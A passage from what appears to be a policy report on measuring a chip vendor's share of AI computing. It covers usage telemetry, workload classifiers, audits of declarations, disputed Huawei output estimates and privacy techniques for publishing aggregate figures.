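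Training produces less usage data. TRL, a library from the company Hugging Face for the later stages of training language models, sends a single report when a training program starts. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the report's contents, which include a code for the type of accelerator. The codes include "npu", PyTorch's name for Ascend chips, and "mlu", its name for chips from the Chinese company Cambricon. TRL can therefore detect Chinese hardware that vLLM's code would miss. As in PyTorch, the code "cuda" probably covers both AMD and Nvidia chips, so an analyst would also have to check the chip's model name to tell them apart.

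TRL's reports don't include how long training lasted, and they put every job on 65 or more chips into one group. A job that runs on 65 chips for an hour uses 65 chip-hours, while one that runs on 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million, about 110,000 times as much. If both ran on the same kind of chip with the same settings, TRL would send the same report for each.

### Nvidia's fleet-management service

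The most detailed telemetry comes from software that data-centre operators use to look after their machines. Nvidia launched a free service of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). An operator installs a small program on each machine, and the program sends data such as utilisation, power draw, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud. The operator can then see the GPUs in all its data centres on one screen.

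These readings are close to what compute accounting needs. Nvidia could estimate delivered computation from the chip's model and a continuous record of its utilisation, as long as the record includes one of the chip's finer counters. Nvidia says the service works with any software stack. It has published the program's source code, so operators can check what data leaves their machines.

Fleet Intelligence can also confirm that a chip is genuine, through a process called attestation. The chip measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and reports whether they match. A regulator could use attestation to check that the chips in a declaration exist and have approved firmware, but it wouldn't prove that the utilisation figures were correct.

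Nvidia described the product from the start as an "opt-in, customer-installed service", and the early users it names are cloud companies such as Lambda and IREN. The service supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not the older A100. Attestation doesn't yet work on Hopper chips, which include the H200s in the January 2026 export rule. Even if every eligible operator joined, Nvidia would have excellent data on its own part of AI computing but no figure for the total, which it would need to calculate its share. Nvidia also has more to gain or lose from the result than any other company.

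### Tokens at model routers

A model router gives programmers one account for using models from many companies. OpenRouter, the best-known, passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model and keeps a record for billing. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed such records for more than 100 trillion tokens. Each record included the time, the model, the company that ran it and the number of tokens, but the study doesn't list chip type among the fields.

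The name of the company that served a request sometimes helps identify the software it ran on. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (*DeepSeek Debrief*, 2025) used OpenRouter's data to separate requests that DeepSeek served from those that other companies served with DeepSeek's models. They found that use of its R1 and V3 models on other companies' machines had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release. If a regulator knew that one of those companies rented only Nvidia chips, it could assign that company's tokens to CUDA.

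Usage data can't show which vendor's software produced a token if the model's developer uses several kinds of chip. Zhou and colleagues report that Anthropic rents Google's TPUs and was also due to receive more than half a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, so a token from one of its Claude models could come from any of several software stacks.

A model's country of origin is an even worse guide to the chip it runs on. Yang (2026) reported in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* that Chinese models passed American ones in weekly tokens on OpenRouter in early March. In *China AI System #4*, Liao thinks the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft probably serve the overseas demand for these models. If so, a Chinese model's success abroad may have increased the amount of computing on CUDA, even though someone tracking tokens, as Krishnan suggested, might take it as a defeat for American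 technology.

OpenRouter's data doesn't seem representative enough to measure the share of AI computing that runs on a vendor's software, although Aubakirova and colleagues call it a representative view of how people use language models. It leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run their own models, and it doesn't cover training. Chinese users mostly have local services to choose from, and Zhou and colleagues describe Chinese usage as poorly tracked.

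A cloud company can report which type of chip ran a workload, information that a router lacks. *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative*, by the GPU rental company Runpod, matches workloads to GPUs using production logs from a platform with more than 500,000 developers and businesses. This is encouraging for declarations because it suggests that a provider can produce such statistics from records it already has. However, the results cover only Runpod's customers, who choose from the chips that Runpod offers.

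### Surveys and research papers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has included CUDA among the tools listed in its annual developer survey. Like any count of developers, the answers indicate little about how much computing runs on CUDA, and many respondents may not know what hardware they depend on. The analyst firm Futurum reports in *vLLM Becomes Production Infrastructure at PyTorch Conference 2026* that 63.9% of enterprises deploy AI on platforms managed by a cloud provider, such as Amazon's Bedrock. Programmers on these platforms call a model by name and may never learn which chip runs it.

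Research papers often name the chips used in their experiments. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts these mentions with the search company Zeta Alpha. Its total of 49,339 for 2026 combines counts up to 1 June with a projection for the rest of the year. Nvidia accounts for 44,715 of those mentions, or about 91%.

| Chips | Mentions in 2025 | Projected for 2026 |
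|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all models | about 40,300 | 44,715 |
| Apple | 741 | 998 |
| AMD | 251 | 472 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 137 | 213 |

The 2025 figure for Nvidia follows from the 10.9% growth that the index reports. The projections have been reasonably accurate so far. In the June 2025 edition, Air Street Press forecast that 38,735 papers would cite Nvidia chips that year, about 4% fewer than the later index implies.

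Nvidia's 91% is a share of mentions, not of computing, so a paper that used one gaming card counts the same as one that needed a large cluster. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 6,557 mentions in the 2026 projection, two thirds as many as the H100 and H200 together. Apple ranks ahead of AMD because many researchers run small experiments on a Mac.

Huawei's figure looks far too low. The index has one mention of the Ascend 910 for every 210 mentions of an Nvidia chip, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make one AI chip for every four that Nvidia makes this year. Delay must explain part of the gap, since a new chip takes time to reach users and then to appear in papers. Huawei's customers may also use its chips more for commercial work than for academic research.

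The closed laboratories cause the largest distortion. Mentions of Google's TPUs in papers fell by 7%, although Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Air Street Press warns that citations are "a poor measure of private, API-mediated, or closed-lab usage". (An API is the connection through which one company's program uses another's model.) Its figures on contracts differ greatly from those on papers. OpenAI has contracted for 26 gigawatts of computing capacity, including 10 from Nvidia systems, and Anthropic for 6, including 1 from Nvidia systems. Nvidia's share of the two companies' disclosed capacity is thus about a third, though most of that capacity is not yet running.

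### Correcting for users who don't report

Even if usage data recorded chip-hours perfectly, it would misstate vendors' shares if one vendor's users were more likely to send it. Suppose vendors A and B each supply 1,000 units of computing, and users report 40% of the computing on A's stack but only 10% on B's. A would then account for 80% of the reported computing, although its true share is 50%.

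| | Vendor A | Vendor B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True use | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Use that appears in the reports | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Reported use divided by the reporting rate | 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000 | 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 | 50% |

Dividing by the reporting rate fully corrects the estimate if the rates are right. The corrected share depends only on the ratio between the rates. If both rates halved, A would still appear to have 80%, and the regulator could still correct this if it knew that A's rate was four times B's.

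When a rate is low, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated share. If the regulator believed that B's rate was 20%, it would estimate B's use at 500 units and A's share at 67%. At 5%, the estimates would be 2,000 units and 33%. The reports are the same in all these cases, so the regulator cannot use them to tell which rate is right.

The true reporting rate is hard to find because users who turn reporting off usually leave no record of it, so vLLM's developers can count only the servers that report. They could survey users, but people who switch off telemetry may also ignore surveys. If a cloud provider declared how many vLLM servers run on its own machines, the developers could calculate the reporting rate there, but customers elsewhere may behave differently.

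The rate also has to be the share of computing that is reported, not the share of users who report. Suppose 40% of A's users report, but they are mostly small firms with only 5% of its computing, because the large operators block outgoing connections. The reports would then cover 50 of A's 1,000 units. Dividing by 40% would give an estimate of 125 units, and A's estimated share would be 11% even if the regulator had B's figure right.

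It is hard to tell whether these errors raise or lower the estimate of Nvidia's share overall. Chinese mirrors, vLLM's lack of code for Ascend, and the absence of Google's internal work on TPUs all raise it. Large private clusters of Nvidia chips that report no data lower it, but the errors probably don't cancel out.

### What telemetry can show

Telemetry is better at detecting changes than at measuring levels. A steady error in the reporting rate distorts every month's figure in a similar way, so a large movement can still be real. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens on OpenRouter was as low as 1.2% in late 2024. Over about a year ending in November 2025, it averaged 13% and came close to 30% in some weeks. Errors alone are unlikely to explain that rise, and the weekly data show roughly when it happened. Papers reflect changes much later. Mentions of the H100 and H200 more than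 doubled in the 2026 index, four years after the H100 began shipping.

In an evaluation of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation cited a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads from model-sharing sites since January as evidence of the models' spread. This is reasonable evidence of a trend, because even heavy automation is unlikely to explain so large a rise by itself. It doesn't show how many people ran the models or whether they used CUDA. No government appears to have used telemetry to estimate a stack share.

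Trends in usage data are less reliable when reporting changes. If vLLM's Ascend plug-in began sending full reports, Huawei's share would seem to jump even if nobody had changed chips. In the example above, if B's reporting rate rose from 10% to 15%, A's apparent share would fall from 80% to 73%. A regulator watching for a move away from CUDA would need to know about every change in the reporting software, including changes to its default settings.

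The other good use of this data is to check providers' declarations. vLLM's reports include the cloud provider's name, so they can give a rough minimum for the computing done on that provider's machines. Suppose a provider declares 100,000 chip-hours on H100s, but vLLM's reports from its machines add up to 150,000. Missing reports can't explain the difference, because they would only make vLLM's total smaller. vLLM may have counted idle chips, as in its published example, or the provider may have left something out, and the regulator can ask the provider about the difference. A total of only 20,000 would prove very little, because customers could have used other software or turned reporting off.

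This check is most reliable when nobody has a reason to cheat. vLLM sends its reports as unsigned data, so a vendor could inflate its share by setting up machines to send false ones. Download counts are even easier to inflate. Estève quotes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A legal limit on a vendor's share would make these counts a target for every company near the limit.

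## How accurate the estimate can be

A published stack share needs an error range, because the declarations and usage data behind it will have gaps and mistakes. Some computing goes unreported, and one vendor's chips may be used more heavily than the regulator assumes. Classifiers miscategorize some jobs, and companies may file false figures. Nobody appears to have published an error analysis for a stack share, so the formulas below are derived from its definition, and the numbers are invented unless a source is named.

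### Unreported computing

Suppose declarations cover a fraction *c* of a country's AI computing, and a vendor has a share *s* of the declared part. Its true share *S* also depends on *u*, its share of the undeclared part:

S = cs + (1 − c)u

The regulator doesn't know *u*, the share of undeclared computing that runs on the vendor's stack, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If declarations cover 80% of computing and show a 60% share, declared computing on the vendor's stack is 48% of all computing. The true share is therefore 48% if *u* is 0 and 68% if *u* is 1.

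The width of this range always equals the missing fraction, which is 20 percentage points here. More detailed forms from the companies that already report would not narrow it. The regulator also has to estimate coverage, which requires an independent estimate of total AI computing. If coverage could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the range widens to between 42% and 72%.

Operators' reasons for not reporting are often connected to the chips they use, so the missing operators may not resemble the others, and the 60% estimate could be wrong. The chips missing from declarations to BIS would mostly be Chinese, so Nvidia's true share would be nearer 48%. If Beijing collected the declarations, the chips most likely to be missing would be smuggled ones, nearly all of them Nvidia's.

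ChinaTalk estimates that only about 9% of the world's AI computing power is in China. A regulator with no data on China but complete data on every other country could therefore still estimate the vendor's share of the world total to within a range about nine percentage points wide.

### How hard each vendor's chips work

Perfect records of chips and hours still leave the question of utilisation. Let *p* be vendor A's share of chip-hours multiplied by peak speed, and let *r* be the average utilisation of A's chips divided by that of everyone else's. Then A's share of delivered computation is:

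S = pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p)

An error changes *r* only if it affects one vendor more than another. If both vendors have equal capacity, A's share of the computation is 44% when *r* is 0.8 and 60% when *r* is 1.5.

There is some evidence that Nvidia's H100 runs at higher utilisation than Huawei's Ascend 910C. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to perform 60% as well as the H100. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) gives the 910C's peak as 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 81% of the H100's. If both figures are right, the H100's utilisation is about 1.35 times the 910C's.

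With that ratio, the 49% share of chips in China that ChinaTalk's figures imply for Nvidia would become a 56% share of the work. This assumes every Chinese chip performs like a 910C. It also relies on one lab's result from 2025 or earlier, and DeepSeek has since released a lot of software that should help Ascend chips run faster. The ratio probably also differs between training and serving. A regulator would do better to measure it every year on a sample of real jobs.

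Errors in the ratio *r* affect the share S most when the vendors are evenly matched. For small errors, the share changes by roughly S(1 − S) times the percentage error in *r*, so a 10% error moves a 50% share by 2.5 points but a 95% share by only half a point. Utilisation is therefore a serious problem when estimating Nvidia's share in China but a minor one when comparing Nvidia's and Huawei's output worldwide.

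### What classifiers can recognise

The chip model usually identifies the vendor, so a regulator needs workload classification only for narrower purposes, such as leaving out scientific computing or publishing separate shares for training and serving. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought classification was likely feasible for large workloads. They cited classifiers that had reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using a dataset of more than 3,000 workloads.

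The test behind that figure was narrower than a regulator's task. Tang, Chen and colleagues ran 3,430 training jobs on one cluster of Nvidia V100 chips and labelled them by hand (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022). Classifiers used about a minute of readings, such as power draw and memory use, to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was training. Every labelled job was AI training on the same model of chip, so the 95% is not evidence that a classifier can tell training from serving, or one vendor's stack from another's. The best baseline method was right 93% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job, but 82% on the first minute, when many programs are still loading data.

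Heim and colleagues gave three reasons why such results may not carry over to a working data centre. The researchers had mostly generated their own data, using more uniform software than real customers use. They had tested only a few hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. This last objection is weaker for a stack share, because a regulator can correct a total for known error rates without accusing anyone.

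Newer experiments come closer to what a regulator needs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, taking nine built-in readings once a second. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and scored above 99% on a chip model left out of its training data. But classifiers trained on only one chip model did much worse, and some trained on a consumer chip were right less than half the time on a data-centre chip. All nine models were Nvidia's, so the results give little reason to expect the classifier to work on an Ascend or a TPU without new data.

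The operator of a data centre controls the software that takes those readings and could falsify them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore measured the current from outside, using a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. A classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on AI models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws noticeably less power while updating the model's weights.

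*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different method on the same kind of chip. The method records the work an operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work and caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden among requests to a model. It depends heavily on the reference recordings. If the inspectors forget to record a legitimate type of work, constant alarms reveal the mistake. If the operator tampers with the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm.

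Deliberate disguise also lowered accuracy in the other two studies. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, the classifier caught fewer than half of the disguised samples. But disguise usually slows training, so a company that gains nothing from hiding the nature of its work has little reason to disguise it.

### Correcting for classification errors

An accurate classifier can still produce a misleading total. Suppose training takes up 10% of a vendor's chip-hours, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of training hours and 95% of other hours. It would correctly label 9.5% of all hours as training, but it would also mislabel 4.5% (5% of the remaining 90%) as training, so the regulator would measure a training share of 14%.

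Statisticians call the two accuracy rates *sensitivity* (the proportion of training that the classifier labels as training) and *specificity* (the proportion of other work that it labels as other work). In general:

measured = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true figure gives the correction:

true = (measured + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

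In the example, that is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.09 ÷ 0.90, which gives back 10%.

Rahman and Tajdari report a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 96.9%. At those rates, if training made up 10% of hours, the measured share would be 12.6%, and about a fifth of the hours labelled as training would be something else. In their experiment, under 3% of what was labelled as training was mislabelled, because training made up most of their runs. A data centre that mainly serves users would have far more other work to mislabel.

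The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If specificity in a real data centre were 90% and the regulator believed it was 95%, a true share of 10% would appear as 18.5%, and the correction would reduce it only to 15%. A regulator would need to test the classifier on jobs of known type, in the data centres it covers and on each vendor's chips.

These errors can also distort a comparison between vendors. Suppose A and B each supply 1,000 chip-hours, with 100 of A's and 400 of B's used for training. A's true share of training is 20%. If the regulator classifies 95% of training hours and 95% of other hours correctly, it would measure 140 training hours for A and 410 for B, and A's share would appear to be 25%. Correcting each vendor's figure separately restores the 20%. The errors wouldn't affect the vendors' shares of all computing, which don't depend on the type of work.

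### Identifying the software from a model's answers

Another line of research tries to identify the stack directly. Chips and libraries round numbers slightly differently, which leaves traces in the model's output. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) sent 256 requests to a known model running on 18 combinations of chip, number format and low-level routine. They identified the right combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. In a more realistic test with the serving program SGLang on rented chips, accuracy was 99%.

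This method works well only if the tester knows which model is running and can run it on the candidate hardware for comparison. When Zhang and colleagues tried to identify just the number format of models their classifier had not seen, accuracy ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. They also could not distinguish between versions of CUDA on the same chip, but estimating a software stack's share doesn't require that.

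Their method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, which some services don't reveal. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the text of the answers can be enough for identification. In tests with four serving programs and three hardware devices, identification was perfect when the model always chose its most likely token, and reliable when it chose with some randomness.

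A regulator could use such a test to check whether a service runs an open model on Ascend chips, as it claims. The regulator would learn which stack processed its own requests, but not how many chips the service has or whether other customers' requests go to the same chips.

### False reports

Whether a company gains from a high or a low figure depends on how the government uses it. If market share is the goal, as Sacks proposed, a vendor and the officials who promote its exports look better when the figure is high. If a rule limits the share, or a competition authority is investigating the vendor, the vendor and the cloud companies that rely on its chips gain from a low figure. In either case, a company with smuggled chips has a reason to leave them out.

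Estimates of a rival's output are open to the same pressure. McGuire writes that concern about Huawei as a competitor partly drove the decision to allow H200 sales, and argues that Huawei's small output shows that the export controls are working. A high estimate of Huawei's production therefore supports selling chips to China, and a low one supports restricting sales. This is a reason to prefer estimates with published workings, though it isn't evidence that anyone has altered a figure.

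The effect of a false report depends on its form. If a vendor with a true share *p* gets a fraction *m* of its computing left out of the declarations, its reported share is:

p(1 − m) ÷ (1 − pm)

If a vendor's true share is 60%, leaving out a tenth of its computing lowers the estimate to 57%. Attributing that tenth to another vendor lowers the estimate to 54%, because the total stays the same.

Checking a small random sample of a provider's list of chips can catch large falsehoods. If a fraction *f* of the chips on the list don't exist, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 1% of the entries are false, checking 300 serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding one, whether the list has 20,000 chips or 200,000. But sampling the list can't reveal chips that the provider left off it. To find those chips, an auditor has to start from the vendor's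 shipping records and ask each buyer to account for a random selection.

Avellar and Grunewald rate tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents low for effectiveness, because companies can forge documents. They give high ratings to on-site inspections and to a new idea, *random return requests*, which require the end user to send back selected chips at short notice. But inspections can fail too. In a 2026 indictment, for example, US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

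An auditor can't tell how many hours a chip has been used, or what software it ran, just by confirming that it works and has the right serial number. To find out, the auditor would compare job logs with bills, or measure power on a few randomly chosen machines.

Penalties make rare checks more useful. A company that cares only about money will cheat if its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a false declaration is worth $10 million and the regulator catches one in five, the penalty must exceed $50 million to prevent cheating. Even a large penalty does little to deter a company that has no assets or customers within the regulator's reach.

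### Sales records and power use

Outside evidence can narrow the range by limiting what the missing computing could be. In the first example, a regulator with no information about the undeclared 20% had to accept a range from 48% to 68%. If sales records showed that the vendor had supplied between a quarter and a half of that missing computing, the range would shrink to between 53% and 58%.

Public records alone can give a fairly close estimate for large American companies. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Using analysts' estimates to divide that up, Epoch AI attributes about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft. A rough calculation from Microsoft's capital spending gives 18%. The same comparison suggested that analysts' older figures for Meta were too low, so Epoch raised its estimate from about 11% to 13%. A regulator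 with access to Nvidia's order books should be able to make a more accurate estimate, although much of the hardware passes through server makers and other intermediaries.

Electricity limits how much computing a site can do. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, so 10.2 megawatts can run about 1,000 of these servers, or 8,000 chips, at full load. If an operator with that much power for its servers declared 12,000 H100s at full load all month, the regulator would know something was wrong. The operator could still own 12,000 H100s and leave many idle.

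Power use is much less useful for dividing the total between vendors, because Huawei's systems need far more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same computing. Unless the regulator knows which chips a data center uses, the same electricity bill could reflect very different amounts of computing.

### The dispute over Huawei's output

Estimates of Chinese supply are the hardest of these to check, and the best-documented disagreement is about how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025. In June 2025, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a Congressional hearing that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Zafar clarifies in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that this figure was a maximum.

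In September 2025, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues) estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, about four times the reported 200,000, which it called "significantly off the mark". The estimate included 653,000 910Cs. An analyst at Mizuho Securities had predicted 700,000 chips in May, and McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000.

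Later figures are closer to SemiAnalysis's estimate. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000, and IDC counted 812,000 shipped. Analysts may share some sources, so these figures may not be fully independent, but nothing published since supports a figure near 200,000.

Part of the gap may come from counting different things. A chip package contains one or more *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and a 910C has two. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls, and was using up that stockpile. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign memory. The 200,000 figure might have been a fair estimate of what Chinese factories could make without those stocks, but neither account of Kessler's testimony explains how he reached it.

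These figures are easy to confuse, even in retrospect. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The firm's September article has a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, but it is a forecast of how many 910Cs could be built with Chinese-made memory in 2026.

The disagreement over Huawei's shipments has a large effect on estimates of Nvidia's share in China. If Huawei had shipped 200,000 chips in 2025 instead of 812,000, Nvidia's share of the cards shipped there would have been 65%, not the 55% in IDC's data. The effect is smaller in a worldwide comparison of computing power. McGuire calculates that 800,000 Huawei chips would amount to about 5% of Nvidia's output for the year, so 200,000 would be a little over 1%. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined output would be 95% if Huawei made 800,000 chips and 99% if it made 200,000.

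Forecasts are even less reliable. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 because the company would run out of foreign memory. Epoch AI expects it to nearly double, to 1.5 million chips. Half of those would be a new model that Epoch thinks uses a slower kind of memory, which Chinese factories can make in large quantities. A regulator should therefore base a stack share on past production and revise it as better counts become available.

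Production is also only one of the unknowns. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) lists the chips China already has, legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last as others. It puts the ratio of American to Chinese computing power between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. China's share of the two countries' total would then be between 7.7% and 10%, a gap of only about two percentage points, but the higher figure is 30% larger than the lower one.

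### The precision to expect

No one has tried to measure a stack share in full, so these figures are judgements. In a cooperative country, where the law requires every large operator to report and auditors can visit, a regulator could plausibly cover 95% of computing and know the vendors' relative utilisation to within 10%. If the declarations then showed a 60% share, the true share would be between 55% and 64%, even with both errors at their worst. Audits should keep false reports from adding much error, so a published figure would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

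China, for example, would not cooperate with an American regulator. Nvidia's share of the computing power there is 49% on ChinaTalk's figures, but Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone means it could be anywhere from 44% to 69%. If the supply of other chips could also be a quarter higher or lower than ChinaTalk estimates, the range widens to 39% to 74%. If Nvidia's chips could also have up to 1.5 times the utilisation of the others, the top of the range rises to 81%.

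These errors are unlikely to all skew the estimate in the same direction. A realistic margin of error seems to be about 15 percentage points either side of a central estimate, or perhaps 20 when supply is changing as fast as it has in 2026. An estimate with that margin would be enough to tell a share of 30% from one of 70%, but not 45% from 55%.

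## Privacy and commercial secrecy

A regulator could narrow those error margins by collecting more detailed records, but these would expose more about the people and companies behind them. They could reveal developers' personal data, such as names and IP addresses, and cloud customers' secrets about their models. They could also reveal cloud providers' secrets, including how many chips they own, how many of those sit idle and who rents the rest.

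Telemetry comes from individual machines, so it mostly risks exposing developers and customers. Declarations can leave out customers' names, but a total can still reveal one company's figures when only a few large companies contribute to it.

### What each kind of record gives away

Heim and colleagues sorted cloud providers' records into five levels. The right-hand column is mostly inference from the kinds of data they list.

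| Level | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|
| Customer | Who works on a project, where they are and when they log in |
| Billing | How large the project is, when it began and how much of its capacity the provider has sold |
| Cluster | Whether the chips are training a model or serving one, and how the customer has split the work between machines |
| Node | Which number formats the customer uses and how efficient its code is |
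| Workload | The model itself, its training data and the methods behind it |

Billing records can reveal commercial secrets of both customers and providers. A rival who saw a lab's rental jump to tens of thousands of linked chips could guess that the lab had begun training a new flagship model. In the sample declaration described earlier, about 8% of the provider's chip-hours were neither rented nor used, and knowing this would help a customer negotiate a discount.

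Technical measurements can reveal what a customer is doing even if nobody looks at its code. For example, chips usually stay steadily busy during training, while their use rises and falls with demand when they serve a model. Heim and colleagues warn that some of this metadata could also reveal details of the customer's own data. They say that providers do not usually count an individual customer's operations by number format, and that a provider that did so would have to explain the practice clearly in its terms of service.

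The sample declaration requires only an average over all customers, so the regulator never receives an individual customer's readings.

Providers generally don't look at customers' code and data. Their terms of service allow it only with permission, when legally required, or when needed to keep the machines working, and many providers log which employees had access and why. They also have a commercial reason not to look. A lab's model may be worth more than its cloud contract, and some of the largest providers build competing models.

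### How a total can expose one company

Suppose a country has three cloud providers, which deliver 60, 30 and 10 units of AI computing in half a year, and the regulator publishes only the total of 100. The second provider can subtract its own 30 and learn that the other two delivered 70 in total. It then knows that the largest delivered at most 70, which is less than 17% above the true figure of 60.

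National statistical offices have the same problem whenever a few firms dominate an industry. Many of them use the *p% rule*, which forbids publishing a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p%. The second-largest contributor can always make the closest estimate of this kind, and its target is the largest. The office may therefore publish only if:

total − largest − second largest ≥ (p ÷ 100) × largest

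The left side is the amount that everyone else supplied, 10 in the example, which blurs the second company's estimate. If p is 20, the right side is 12 and the office can't publish, but if p is 15, the right side is 9 and it can. Statistical offices usually keep the value of p secret because a reader who knew it could narrow down the hidden figures.

A simpler rule, requiring at least three contributors, would have allowed the total to be published. Even the p% rule assumes that companies don't pool what they know. If the second- and third-largest providers shared their figures, they could calculate the largest provider's figure exactly.

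The world total would easily pass a 20% rule. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so the companies outside the top two would need to supply only about 5% of the total. Narrower figures are more difficult. The sample declaration has one row for each chip model in each country, and many of those rows would cover only one or two operators. A separate share for TPUs would mostly describe Google's own computing.

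Grouping all of Nvidia's rivals together helps hide each company's figures, but not always enough. If the regulator publishes a total of 100 units and a 60% share for Nvidia, anyone can work out that the rivals' chips delivered 40 units. If only two companies run those chips, each can subtract its own part to find the other's. When statistical offices withhold a figure, they also withhold a second one so that nobody can recover the first by subtraction. The regulator could likewise publish the share but not the total, though this would protect companies only partly because Epoch AI and others publish estimates of the total.

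Publishing the total repeatedly adds another risk. If the total rises from 100 to 130 in a half-year when only one provider opened a large data centre, that provider's rivals can make a good guess at the size of the site.

### Coarser figures, published later

The easiest remedy is to publish less precise figures. If the regulator said only that the total was between 80 and 120 units, the second provider could conclude only that the largest had at most 90, which is 50% above the true figure. Rounding the share to the nearest five percentage points would lose little information, since even in a cooperative country the estimate is accurate only to about five points either way. A wider band, such as 50% to 75%, would hide most of the changes that officials want to see.

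The regulator could also wait before publishing. Nvidia's shipments of computing power nearly tripled in a year, so a two-year-old total is a poor guide to a company's current capacity. The regulator would still get the new figures immediately, but outsiders couldn't check them until after officials had used them.

Both remedies are established practice. Until 2023, for example, US antitrust agencies had a safe harbour for health-care companies that shared price and wage data through surveys. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute to each figure, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The three providers in the example would not meet the last two conditions.

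### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Coarse or delayed publication doesn't hide anything from the regulator. If companies don't trust the regulator either, they can use *secure multiparty computation*, a family of methods for calculating a result from several parties' data without any of them showing its data to the others.

A sum is the easiest case. Each provider splits its figure into three numbers. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum of all three equal its figure. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two providers.

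| | Held by provider 1 | Held by provider 2 | Held by provider 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 (60 units) | 512 | 871 | 677 | 2,060 |
| Provider 2 (30 units) | 204 | 395 | 431 | 1,030 |
| Provider 3 (10 units) | 748 | 93 | 169 | 1,010 |
| Sum | 1,464 | 1,359 | 1,277 | 4,100 |

Each provider then adds up the column it holds and announces the last three digits of the sum: 464, 359 and 277. These add up to 1,100, and the last three digits give the total, 100. Provider 2 has seen only one random number from each rival, and it can learn nothing about a rival's figure from that number alone.

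But provider 2 still learns the total, so it can subtract its own 30 as before. The method hides the inputs but doesn't prevent a provider from using the result to make inferences about them. The providers could reduce that risk by calculating Nvidia's share inside the same procedure and revealing only the rounded percentage. They could also run the p% test inside the procedure first and reveal nothing if the test fails.

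Secure multi-party computation lets companies calculate a combined result without revealing their individual figures. The calculation takes little computing power, but the companies have to agree on definitions and software, and nobody can inspect the figures they enter. Employers around Boston have used the technique since the mid-2010s to compare men's and women's pay without showing anyone their payrolls, and Estonian researchers used it to link tax and education records. No one appears to have tried it on cloud computing capacity.

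### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one contributor from a published result. It requires that adding or removing any one contributor's data change the probability of any result by no more than a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and ε is a number the publisher chooses. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual way to meet this requirement for a sum is to add random noise with a scale of:

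largest possible contribution ÷ ε

The typical error (the standard deviation) is about 1.4 times that scale. One person can change a count of developers who use CUDA by at most 1, so with ε set at 1, the typical error is about 1.4 people, which is negligible in a count of 10,000.

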